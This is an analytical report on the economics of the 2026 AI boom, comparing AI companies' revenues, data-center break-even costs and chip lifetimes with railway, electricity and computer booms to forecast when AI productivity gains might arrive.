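| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 15% | −109% |

The adjusted margin is operating profit or loss as a share of revenue, excluding some costs such as paying staff in shares. With those costs included, Anthropic lost $567 million in the quarter. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Its adjusted loss was $10.9 billion. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives a loss of $13.5 billion, which probably includes some costs that the adjusted figure omits.

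The two companies also count revenue differently. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 through one of these partners and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic records $100. OpenAI would record $80 in some of its partnerships, so Anthropic's lead is smaller than it appears in the table.

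News reports often use annualized revenue, or run rate, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Willison (2026) collected the run rates Anthropic announced, which rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. The filing supports these figures, since four times the second quarter's revenue is $46 billion. But annualizing a good month's revenue relies on the month repeating, and companies choose how to calculate their run rates.

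OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, roughly 20 percent below its internal target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The reports partly attribute this to a poorly received model, and Forlini describes growing competition. Quarterly revenue should still rise, because three months at that rate would bring in $12.5 billion, 25 percent more than in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between those quarters.

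The hyperscalers' cloud divisions, which rent out computers, are growing more slowly than the AI companies but from a larger base. In a post on data center debt, Tunguz puts annual growth at 37 percent for Amazon, 43 percent for Microsoft and 82 percent for Google. Carpinelli and colleagues caution that these companies don't separate AI from ordinary services such as web hosting, which probably still brought in most of their cloud revenue at the start of 2026.

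Adding cloud revenue to the AI companies' revenue would also count some money twice. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $50 to run the model, the two companies report a total of $150 in revenue, but the customer has spent only $100.

### Growth compared with railways and internet firms

Anthropic and OpenAI together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, around five times as much as a year earlier. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026. British railways' revenue, by contrast, grew much more slowly than their network from 1844 to 1850, at about 11 percent a year.

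Some internet companies also grew quickly, but they were much smaller than AI companies. Amazon's sales rose elevenfold in two years, from $148 million in 1997 to $1.6 billion in 1999, according to its annual reports. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in one year to $17 billion. Amazon still took years to make a profit, so fast early growth doesn't guarantee that a company will soon cover its costs.

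Revenue has caught up with AI spending faster than it did with railway spending, partly because a railway line earns nothing until it opens, whereas AI companies can sell a new model on chips they already rent.

### A break-even calculation

The revenue that a group of data centers needs in order to pay for itself is roughly:

revenue a year = (depreciation + required return) × capital ÷ margin

Depreciation is the share of the investment that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The required return is what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. The margin is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff, but before the cost of buildings and chips.

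The five companies are spending $800 billion in 2026. About two-thirds, or $533 billion, goes to chips and other computing equipment, which might last 5 years. The other $267 billion goes to buildings and power equipment, which might last 20. Depreciation is $533 billion ÷ 5 + $267 billion ÷ 20, or about $120 billion a year, which is 15 percent of the spending. A 10 percent return on $800 billion adds $80 billion. To cover both, the data centers must earn $200 billion a year after running costs, which requires about $333 billion in annual revenue at a 60 percent margin.

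This formula slightly overstates the revenue needed because it applies the return to the full $800 billion every year, even after investors have recovered part of it. Equal annual payments, like those on a mortgage, would come to $172 billion and lower the revenue needed to about $290 billion.

The margin could also easily be too low. At 50 percent, the data centers would need $400 billion a year. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimates that Anthropic kept about 44 percent of its second-quarter revenue after direct costs, which include computing. This differs from the margin in the formula, because the rent Anthropic pays for chips already covers their owners' depreciation and profit. But data center owners receive only part of what customers spend on AI. If AI companies passed on 56 cents of every dollar, customers would have to spend about $600 billion for the owners to receive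 $333 billion. Customers could spend less than that, because AI companies also rent chips to train new models and have paid for some of that with investors' money.

Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $118 billion a year, based on Anthropic's third-quarter pace and OpenAI's reported run rate, but they are only part of the market. Google sells its own models, and Meta uses its data centers mostly for its own apps, so any return for Meta would come largely through advertising and would not appear as AI revenue.

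If the companies spent another $800 billion in each of the following four years, they would need to earn about $1.7 trillion a year by the end. Tunguz's own estimate is $1.35 trillion. To reach that, earnings would have to grow 55 percent a year for five years from about $150 billion today. Companies worldwide spend about $1.4 trillion a year on business software. AI companies would have trouble earning as much again from software budgets alone, so they would probably need some of the money that employers now spend on wages.

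### Why chips cannot wait for demand

The last column below applies the same formula but assumes that everything lasts 50 years, about as long as a railway, to show how much of the pressure comes from the chips. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, except in the last row.

| | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 7 years | Everything lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 191 | 120 | 90 | 16 |
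| Return at 10 percent | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Revenue needed at a 60 percent margin** | **452** | **333** | **283** | **160** |
| Value left after 10 years, in billions | 133 | 133 | 133 | 640 |

The railway-like investment needs less than half as much revenue as the data centers. More importantly, the line would still be worth 80 percent of what it cost after ten years without customers. After the same ten years, the owner of the data centers would have buildings and power connections worth 17 percent of the original investment, and would need to buy $533 billion of new chips before serving anybody.

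Delayed revenue costs investors money even when the asset lasts. If investors require a return of 10 percent a year, a dollar that earns nothing for ten years must then bring back $2.59. Level 3's fiber came into use too late for its shareholders, but the public kept a working network. Unused AI chips would leave the public with much less.

One advantage of chips' short lives is that a glut would not last long. British railways had surplus track for decades, but if data center owners stopped buying chips, most of the excess would be obsolete within about five years. Data center owners can also cut spending partway through a project by putting up the building and ordering fewer chips, whereas a railway company that stopped halfway through a tunnel lost the money it had spent on it.

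### Does revenue cover the cost today?

In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, written for the newsletter Exponential View, Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers in service. They regard this as AI's main advantage over the many earlier booms that ended in a bust, in which companies built ahead of paying customers. Revenue would have to grow 64 percent a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to build over the next two years.

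The estimate fits with the larger sums above because much of the 2026 spending has not yet produced a working data center. Growth of 64 percent a year for two years multiplies revenue by about 2.7. If revenue is now 1.43 times the yearly cost and must grow that much just to break even, the yearly cost is set to rise almost fourfold over the same period.

Growth of 64 percent a year is about 13 percent a quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI each grew by almost 50 percent in the third quarter, so they could slow down a lot and still meet the target. But OpenAI's run rate was flat in October and November, and the growth rates that Tunguz gives for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud divisions were also below the target.

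Carpinelli and colleagues reached a similarly favorable conclusion in January. They calculated that, at the prices and usage of the time, new data centers would pay back their cost quickly, and that the services they sell could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment had. They warned that owners would have to replace their equipment often and that future demand was uncertain. Both estimates depend on prices, which could fall if companies quadruple the supply of computing and demand doesn't grow as much.

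### How long do the chips last?

A chip can stop being worth running long before it breaks. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so rents for older ones fall. Once the rent no longer covers the electricity and the space, the owner should switch the old chip off. This can happen sooner where power is scarce, because each old chip uses power that a new one could use more profitably.

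In the table above, cutting the life of the chips from five years to three raises the revenue needed by more than a third. If an owner's accounts assume five years but the chips last three, reported profits will look too high at first, and the owner will later report a large loss. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that lenders accept aircraft as security because aircraft earn money for a long time, and that chips are riskier because their value depends on how AI models develop. Aldasoro and colleagues report that some investors already worry about what data centers will be worth in the long run.

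Demand in late 2026 seems strong enough to keep older chips busy. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). According to Nolan, this costs Anthropic significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. Companies would not pay extra for short-term computing if plenty of chips were idle. But a shortage can end quickly when several large projects open at once, so current rents are weak evidence of what a chip will earn in its fourth or fifth year.

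### When suppliers pay their customers

Some of the money AI companies spend on computing comes from their computing suppliers. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Hyperscalers put $15 billion into Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything. If other investors then buy shares in the AI company at a higher price, the cloud company can also report a gain on its stake. Amazon recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026. If investors lose confidence in the AI company, the cloud company can lose the AI company's payments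 and the value of its stake at the same time.

This is less of a concern for Anthropic than it was. Its $15 billion from hyperscalers was almost as much as its $17 billion of operating costs in the first half of 2026, but its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months, so customers were already paying its running costs. It then raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. However, it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

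OpenAI depends much more on investors. Forlini reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has about $130 billion, enough for nearly three years at that rate. According to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), it has also agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $50 billion.

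If Warren and Gildea's 143 percent includes what OpenAI pays for computing, part of that figure comes from investors' money, which data center owners would lose if investors stopped funding OpenAI. OpenAI has reportedly struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and valuation it sought. It plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, which would require it to publish accounts, as Anthropic does.

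## Which past technologies should AI be compared with?

Forecasters compare AI with at least four groups of past cases, which lead to very different forecasts. Railways and fiber networks suggest that share prices will crash within a few years. Electricity and computers suggest that productivity growth will speed up sometime between the 2030s and the 2060s. Consumer apps suggest hundreds of millions of users and little effect on national productivity. The industrial revolution suggests that the growth rate could rise permanently. Electricity and computers are probably the best guide to when productivity will rise, but there are very few such cases, and counting from a different starting point can shift the forecast by ten years.

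### Four reference classes

| Reference class | Examples | What the past cases suggest for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure booms | Canals, railways, fiber | A likely bust, with most of the gains going to users |
| General purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | An extra 1 to 1.5 points of annual productivity growth for a decade or two, after a lag of 15 to 80 years |
| Consumer software | Instagram, TikTok | Very fast adoption, little change in national productivity |
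| Changes in the growth regime | Farming, the industrial revolution | Growth that becomes several times faster, or more, and stays there |

Past infrastructure booms are most useful for forecasting what investors will earn. *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet* (Lu, 2026) compares the present with 1885, when railroad shares made up more than 80 percent of active trading on the New York Stock Exchange. In the panic of 1893, a third of American railroads went bankrupt. But these booms don't predict when productivity gains will arrive, because the gains came mostly after the crash for British railways and before it for American electricity.

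ChatGPT spread like consumer software, but faster. It reached a million users within five days of its launch, 30 times faster than Instagram and 6 times faster than TikTok, according to Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*. Smartphone apps reached most Americans while the country's productivity growth fell to about 1.5 percent, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a surge in productivity. Lu, an adviser at the investment firm KKR, goes further, arguing that fifty years of digital innovation brought adoption without productivity gains and that AI's economic benefits will also take decades. But he leaves out 1995–2004, when American output per hour grew twice as fast as before. AI also differs from Instagram because companies buy it to do work they would otherwise pay staff to do.

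The fourth class comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which fitted estimates of world output over two million years to three periods of steady growth that he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew roughly a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, and multiplied by a few hundred before the next period began. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a new period could begin within the next century, with output doubling in days.

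Under his pattern, the timing of the next change depends on how much the economy has grown since the last one. World output is very roughly a hundred times what it was in 1820. If the industrial mode ends once output has grown 200-fold to 400-fold, then at 3 percent growth a year it would end in 24 to 47 years, between 2050 and 2073. But there have been only two such transitions, and nobody measured output during either.

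### The White House estimates

The White House also uses the industrial revolution as a comparison. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could pull some countries ahead of the rest, as industrialization did in the nineteenth century. Most of the estimates it collects come from models of the economy, and none come from the industrial revolution. These models forecast that AI will raise GDP by between 1 and 45 percent over about ten years. The Council also cites an estimate that information technology had raised American GDP by about 14 percent by 2010. Most of the studies it lists forecast a smaller gain from AI.

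One figure in the Council's table is an annual growth rate. It comes from a 2001 paper in which Hanson modeled an economy where machines can do every human task, and found growth of at least 45 percent a year. The highest of the other estimates, from a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), is also 45 percent, but that is the total gain after ten years, equivalent to 3.8 percent a year. At Hanson's rate, output would be about 41 times larger after ten years. The Council treats Hanson's case as outside the scope of its analysis, which covers AI that can do only some human tasks.

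The Council also argues that AI's effect so far already seems to rule out the lowest estimates, because AI investment added an annualized 1.3 percent to GDP in the first half of 2025. This confuses the effect of building AI with the effect of using it. Construction spending adds to GDP while it lasts, as it did with railways, but the low estimates are of how much more people will produce by using AI. A country could build data centers at a record pace and still gain only 1 percent from using them.

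### One model, two reference classes

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) ran the same forecast with two historical comparisons for AI. They started from DICE, a standard model of how the economy and the climate affect each other, and added an AI industry that can raise productivity and automate work. AI affects growth about as much as information technology did in one version, and has the effect of an industrial revolution in the other. The climate results below assume that governments do little to cut emissions.

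| | DICE without the AI boost | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person in 2100, a year | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, billions of tonnes of CO₂ | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Lasting loss of consumption from AI's effect on the climate | – | 1.6% | 23.2% |

Income per person doubles every 33 years at 2.1 percent growth and every 17 years at 4.1 percent. Ye and colleagues tested many other assumptions, such as how quickly data centers become cleaner, and concluded that the choice between the two versions of AI created more uncertainty about warming.

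The industrial revolution version uses settings that multiply growth by about 2.3, close to the average for three past revolutions. It could instead have used the number of percentage points by which growth rose in those revolutions. The last two columns apply each method to the 1.8 percent growth that DICE projects without an AI boost.

| Revolution | Growth before and after, a year | Multiplied by | Rise in points | 1.8% growth, multiplied | 1.8% growth, plus the points |
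|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, England | 0.2% to 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.3 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Second, world | 0.54% to 1.20% | 2.24 | 0.7 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Third, world | 1.20% to 2.50% | 2.08 | 1.3 | 3.7% | 3.1% |

Adding the rise in growth from the first industrial revolution gives 2.1 percent, the same growth as in the version where AI resembles information technology. So two forecasters could agree that AI is like the industrial revolution and still get growth rates that differ by more than a factor of two, depending on whether they add or multiply. Multiplying makes sense if a new technology speeds up whatever growth already exists, and adding makes sense if it brings a fixed stream of improvements. Three cases are too few to tell which is right.

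The two versions also overlap, because the third industrial revolution is the digital one. Ye and colleagues credit it with doubling world growth after 1970, but their other version, meant to resemble information technology, adds only 0.3 points. The doubling includes everything else that happened in the world economy over that period, such as the industrialization of China. American productivity growth slowed over the same years.

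Their information technology version is also milder than the actual boom in the United States. They deliberately set AI's productivity effect over the first decade at half of economist Daron Acemoglu's prominent low estimate. In this version, income per person is 14 percent higher by 2100. The surge of 1995–2004 alone raised American output per hour by about that much.

### Is AI a normal technology?

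Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist, made the best-known argument for comparing AI with ordinary technologies. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they don't mean it is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that will act on its own, outside the control of people and institutions.

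In his slides on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built with it, and both from its spread. Language models are an invention, for example, and an AI code editor is a product. Early in the spread, individuals use AI to make simple apps, and later people adapt to what it makes possible. Each stage has its own pace, so rapid progress in models doesn't mean that the later stages will speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades because people and organizations have to learn new habits and change their rules.

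They also argue that a model's test scores reveal little about whether a product is useful, because a product has to be reliable. If a job has ten steps and the AI gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it finishes the whole job without an error only about 60 percent of the time. Even METR's 27-hour figure allows for failure half the time, which few companies would accept for payroll.

The strongest evidence for this view is how people use AI at work. Most American workers with access to AI use it for a small part of the week, and few firms have redesigned jobs around it. The view still faces several objections.

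Slow early effects don't show that a technology is ordinary, and the newsletter writer oliviahelens calls that inference a non sequitur in *AI is not normal technology*. The industrial revolution supports her. Steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to British growth between 1760 and 1800, so an economist at the time would have seen nothing unusual. We would expect a slow start from both ordinary technologies and those that change the growth regime, so AI's slow start is weak evidence for either. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on the narrower question of whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035.

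Another objection is that AI is spreading differently from earlier technologies. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) points out that the agricultural and industrial revolutions began in particular places and sectors, while people in almost every industry began using AI at once. It proposes grouping AI with language as a technology for thinking, and expects AI to spread much faster than steam did. A speech the BIS published in April 2026 accepts electricity as the precedent for small early gains but says AI could spread significantly faster. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply, which is that people got AI quickly through devices they already owned, and this doesn't help firms reorganize. Language is also hard to use as a comparison because nobody knows when it began or how it affected output.

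The most important objection for timing is that AI might do some of the adapting itself. A motor could not redesign a factory, but a coding agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records. If this works well, the slowest stage could get faster, though managers would still have to decide what to let the AI do, and someone would have to be responsible for its mistakes. New firms offer a way to test Narayanan and Kapoor's account. It would be much weaker if companies that started with AI quickly took customers from large established ones, because then AI could spread without the old firms adapting. If new firms stay small, or take twenty years to win the market, that would support comparing AI with ordinary technologies.

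Models have improved rapidly since their essay was published in April 2025. This is consistent with their argument, because they expected models to improve faster than organizations change, but it means reliability will hold back fewer uses than it did then.

### Perez's cycle

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economic historian Carlota Perez identifies five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century and argues that they share a pattern. During what she calls the installation period, investors pour money into the new technology and build too much of it. A crash follows, and then a deployment period in which the technology spreads through the whole economy and raises living standards. She says in an Irish Times article that she has "not seen a golden age happening without a crash."

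The table compares this order of events with the productivity record.

| Revolution | Crash | Productivity | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution, with canals | 1790s | English growth rose gradually over several decades | Unclear |
| Steam and railways | 1847 | Railways' largest contribution came in 1850–70 | Yes |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1893 | American factory output per hour grew 1.4% a year in the decade before 1899 and 1.3% in the decade after | No |
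| Mass production | 1929 | Factories gained most in the 1920s; business output per hour grew 2.8% a year in 1947–73 | Partly |
| Information technology | 2000 | Fast growth from 1995 to 2004, then about 1.5% a year | Partly |

Only the railways clearly fit the pattern of a crash followed by a golden age. Mass production fits if its golden age was the decades after the Second World War, and the Council of Economic Advisers supports this, saying that technological investments made during the Depression produced gains in the 1950s and 1960s. But the factory gains of the 1920s came before the 1929 crash. The steel period might fit better with data from Germany, where much of the new industry was. After the crash of 2000, America had four more good years and then a long slowdown, which doesn't look much like a golden age.

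Perez treats AI as an extension of the information technology revolution, which she dates from the 1970s. That revolution has already had a crash, so deployment should be well under way, but the article describes AI as still in its manic installation phase. If AI is instead the start of a sixth revolution, her theory predicts a crash and then a golden age, perhaps in the 2030s or 2040s. The theory doesn't determine which view is correct, and the two lead to very different forecasts.

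Perez's theory also doesn't give forecasters a date. According to michaelburnett3's *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, Perez claims that the cycles repeat in structure but not in length. She thinks governments have to create new institutions before a golden age can start, as they did with antitrust agencies and welfare states. If the golden age doesn't come, a supporter of the theory can always blame the institutions. The theory is still useful as a warning that a crash wouldn't mean AI had failed.

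### What hundreds of booms show

Researchers can get around the shortage of cases by collecting many more, including technologies that flopped. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required companies to build something physical. Warren and Gildea report that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, and that share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. The busts included British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. A smaller study of 51 innovations from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries found almost the same rate, with 37 of them, or 73 percent, leading to bubbles, according to *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*.

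Warren and Gildea find that AI shares two features with the busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that do only AI, and outsiders are funding the construction, largely with debt. Unlike the busts, AI already earns enough to cover its yearly costs.

How much that difference should lower the chance of a bust depends on how often past booms that ended in a bust also had revenue above their costs at this stage. As a hypothetical example, suppose 150 of 200 booms ended in a bust, and 20 percent of those 150 had revenue above their costs at this stage, compared with 60 percent of the other 50. That makes 30 booms in each group that looked like AI, so the chance of a bust would fall from 75 percent to 50 percent. If revenue above costs had been common among the busts too, the chance would barely change.

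*200年股市研究警示：AI投资黄金期2027或结束* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, summarizes a Deutsche Bank study of 19 technological revolutions over more than 200 years. The bank treats ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the point when generative AI became a commercial product. In seven comparable information technologies, shares reached their median peak relative to the rest of the market 5.42 years after the technology became a commercial product, which would be spring 2028 for AI. By the tenth year, about half of the median extra return had disappeared. The bank also says three of its five historical warning signs are already present.

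These studies measure share prices, which can move very differently from the technology's effect on the economy. British railway shares fell by 64 percent in the late 1840s, just before railways made their largest contribution to productivity. People who bought early can also still make a profit after a fall of 58 percent. A share that rises from $100 to $300 during the boom and then falls by 58 percent is worth $126.

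*Capital market assumptions April 2026* (2026), from the investment company Ninety One, finds that total returns on the whole American stock market during past technological transitions were very close to the long-run average of 8 to 10 percent a year before inflation. Returns were somewhat higher while people were first adopting the technology and lower later. This suggests that a technology's effect on growth doesn't determine what shareholders earn, and that stock market studies are therefore not very informative about the size or date of a productivity surge.

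Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to avoid choosing past technologies for comparison. Their premise is that the largest technology firms are investing so much that they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. They therefore ask how large a productivity boom the firms must expect for the investment projected through 2027 to make sense. The answer shows what investors believe, which can be wrong. Applied to the £44 million that British railways spent in 1847, the same calculation would have implied an income that the new lines never earned.

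### Few cases, and not independent ones

Steam, electricity and computers each took at least 15 years to raise national productivity noticeably. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for small samples, estimates the chance that the next case will follow the pattern by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, then dividing the first by the second. With three successes in three cases, that gives (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 80 percent. So even if nothing about AI were unusual, there would be about a one in five chance that it broke the pattern. An estimate based on only two changes in growth regime would be weaker still.

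The cases also overlap. Railways ran on steam, but the two appear in different classes, and both cases rely partly on the same British growth between 1830 and 1870. The internet and AI both run on computers. Perez's five revolutions are largely the same events, so agreement between her theory and a list of general purpose technologies isn't separate evidence.

Large samples have the same problem. If Gildea's 200 booms were independent, the true rate of busts would probably be between 69 and 81 percent. But booms come in clusters. Radio, aircraft and electric utility shares all rose in the 1920s and fell together after 1929, so treating them as three busts counts one crash three times. If the 200 booms contain only about 20 separate episodes, the plausible range widens to between 56 and 94 percent.

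A more serious problem is that economists classed technologies as general purpose because they succeeded. Steam, electricity and computers are famous for having raised productivity, so studying them can show how long success takes but not how likely it is. In the 1950s, nuclear power was a strong candidate for the next general purpose technology, and a forecaster who classed it as one would have predicted a productivity surge that never came. Gildea's sample is better because it includes nuclear power, although it still leaves out technologies too obscure for anyone to have recorded.

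Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of including every failed technology in the comparison class. That produces a low chance of success, which doesn't apply to AI, because 45 percent of American workers already use it for their jobs. The relevant class is technologies that were equally widespread at the same age, and there are very few of those.

### When does the lag start?

The lag was about 40 years for electricity, counting from the first central power stations, and 24 years for computers, counting from the first microprocessor. To turn these lags into dates for AI, a forecaster needs a starting year, and at least three are defensible.

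| Start | What happened | With a 24-year lag | With a 40-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A neural network trained on graphics chips won an image recognition contest by a wide margin | 2036 | 2052 |
| 2017 | Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 2041 | 2057 |
| 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | 2046 | 2062 |

The forecasts span 26 years. Comparing AI with electricity instead of computers adds 16 years, and starting the AI lag in 2022 instead of 2012 adds another 10. Measuring the computer lag from the personal computers of the early 1980s, about 15 years before the surge, gives 2027, 2032 or 2037 instead, depending on the start date for AI.

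The starting event for AI should resemble the starting event for the older technology, so some of these combinations don't make sense. Intel's microprocessor was a component that engineers used to build other things, so it is closer to the transformer than to ChatGPT. Edison's station sold electricity to ordinary customers, so it is closer to ChatGPT. The next table matches the events this way, using 1919 as the start of the electric surge and 1995 as the start of the computer surge.

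| Past event | Years until the surge | Similar event for AI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831, Faraday generates current | 88 | About 1950, early AI research | 2038 |
| 1882, Edison sells power | 37 | 2022, ChatGPT | 2059 |
| 1894, electricity reaches 1% of factory power | 25 | Probably 2023, AI reaches 1% of work hours | 2048 |
| 1971, Intel's microprocessor | 24 | 2017, the transformer | 2041 |
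| 1981, the IBM PC | 14 | 2022, ChatGPT | 2036 |

Matching the events narrows the range only slightly, to 23 years. The three forecasts from electricity alone span 21 years, so agreeing on the right technology to compare AI with wouldn't settle the date. If lags have been getting shorter, as they have for the first use of new technologies in each country, the forecasts from electricity are probably too late.

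All of these dates assume that AI will cause a productivity surge and that the surge will be of ordinary size, raising productivity growth across the economy by about a percentage point.

Share-price forecasts are also sensitive to the choice of start date. Deutsche Bank's forecast peak in share prices falls in spring 2028 because the bank counts from ChatGPT's release. Counting from mid-2020, when OpenAI began selling access to a language model, puts the peak at about the end of 2025, which has already passed.

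### Averaging over the classes

A forecaster can weight several classes of technology by how much AI seems to belong in each, then average their forecasts. The average should be of probabilities, not dates. If a forecaster thinks a surge is equally likely to start in 2036 or 2062, averaging the dates gives 2049, a year when they don't expect one to start.

For each year, the calculation is:

chance of a surge by that year = sum over all classes of (weight of the class × chance of a surge by that year if the class is right)

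The weights have to add up to 1. The table gives invented, illustrative chances for each class. It leaves out infrastructure booms because they are little help in predicting when productivity will surge, although they would belong in a forecast of share prices. Electricity and computers have separate rows because their lags differ so much.

| Class | Weight | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
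| Electricity | 0.35 | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| Computers | 0.35 | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Consumer software | 0.20 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Change in growth regime | 0.10 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **Weighted average** | | **16%** | **40%** | **68%** |

The weighted chance of a surge by 2045 is 0.35 × 20 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.20 × 15 + 0.10 × 50, or about 40 percent. Another forecaster, who thinks AI is mostly like computers and takes a change in growth regime more seriously, might use weights of 0.15, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.30 and get 51 percent. The two forecasts differ by only 11 points, although the forecasters disagree strongly about what AI is.

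The starting date can matter almost as much. If the first forecaster counts the computer lag from 2022 instead of 2017, the 70 percent in the computer row might fall to 45 percent, and the average for 2045 would drop from 40 to 31 percent. Writing down the weights lets two people see which assumption they disagree about.

Averages work badly for the size of AI's effect because one class of comparison implies much faster growth than the others. Hanson's model implies growth of 45 percent a year, about 43 points above normal, so a 10 percent weight on it adds 4.3 points to expected annual growth. Electricity and computers imply 1.25 extra points, so a 70 percent weight on them adds only 0.9. Together they give a forecast of about 5 extra points a year, which matches none of the classes. A government planning its budget would learn more from a 70 percent chance of 1.25 extra points and a 10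 percent chance of 43.

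## What do the historical cases imply for the timing of transformative AI?

Past technology booms are better evidence about how long an economy takes to use a technology than about when AI will be able to do most human work. The date of transformative AI depends on both. AI is improving so fast that it may be ready within a few years for work whose results a computer can check, although it is weaker at work that depends on judgment. In past booms, economies took 2 to 24 years to turn a usable technology into faster growth. Forecasts of the growth from AI range from less than 0.1 to more than 25 percentage points a year.

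### Capability plus lag

The date when AI changes the economy is the sum of two parts:

date of impact = date the capability exists + lag until the economy uses it

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, divide the lag further, into the time until companies build the capability into widely used products and the time until those products measurably affect productivity or jobs. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

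Past booms are mostly evidence about the lag between a technology becoming capable and its economic impact, but the usual figures for that lag include years engineers spent developing the technology. For electricity, the lag before the 1920s surge is 37 years counted from Edison's first power station, but 2 years counted from the arrival of cheap utility power in 1917. The two-year figure understates how long factories took to reorganize, because some had been trying out motors since the 1890s. AI companies' customers may also start reorganizing around today's models before better ones arrive, which would shorten the lag once the better models exist.

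The table adds three past lags to three forecasts of when the capability will arrive. In a February 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by roughly 2028, according to Wachter and Wachter. Sarma and colleagues report the other two forecasts. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected human-level AI in about 2033, and AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

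| Capability exists | With a 2-year lag (cheap utility power, 1917, to the surge) | With a 14-year lag (IBM PC, 1981, to the surge) | With a 24-year lag (Niagara hydropower, 1895, to the surge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2030 | 2042 | 2052 |
| 2033 | 2035 | 2047 | 2057 |
| 2047 | 2049 | 2061 | 2071 |

Changing the capability date moves the forecast by up to 19 years, and changing the lag between capability and economic impact moves it by up to 22. Two people who agree about AI's progress can therefore still disagree by roughly two decades on when it will affect the economy.

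These dates are for a productivity surge like those of the 1920s or 1990s, which were too small to count as transformative. The historical cases give a range for the lag, but estimating the size of the change requires other arguments.

### How close is the capability?

In METR's tests, the best public models now succeed half the time at largely software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that this task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, it will reach a working month (about 170 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2028. At the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, when the length doubled about every seven months, the dates would be mid-2028 and mid-2030.

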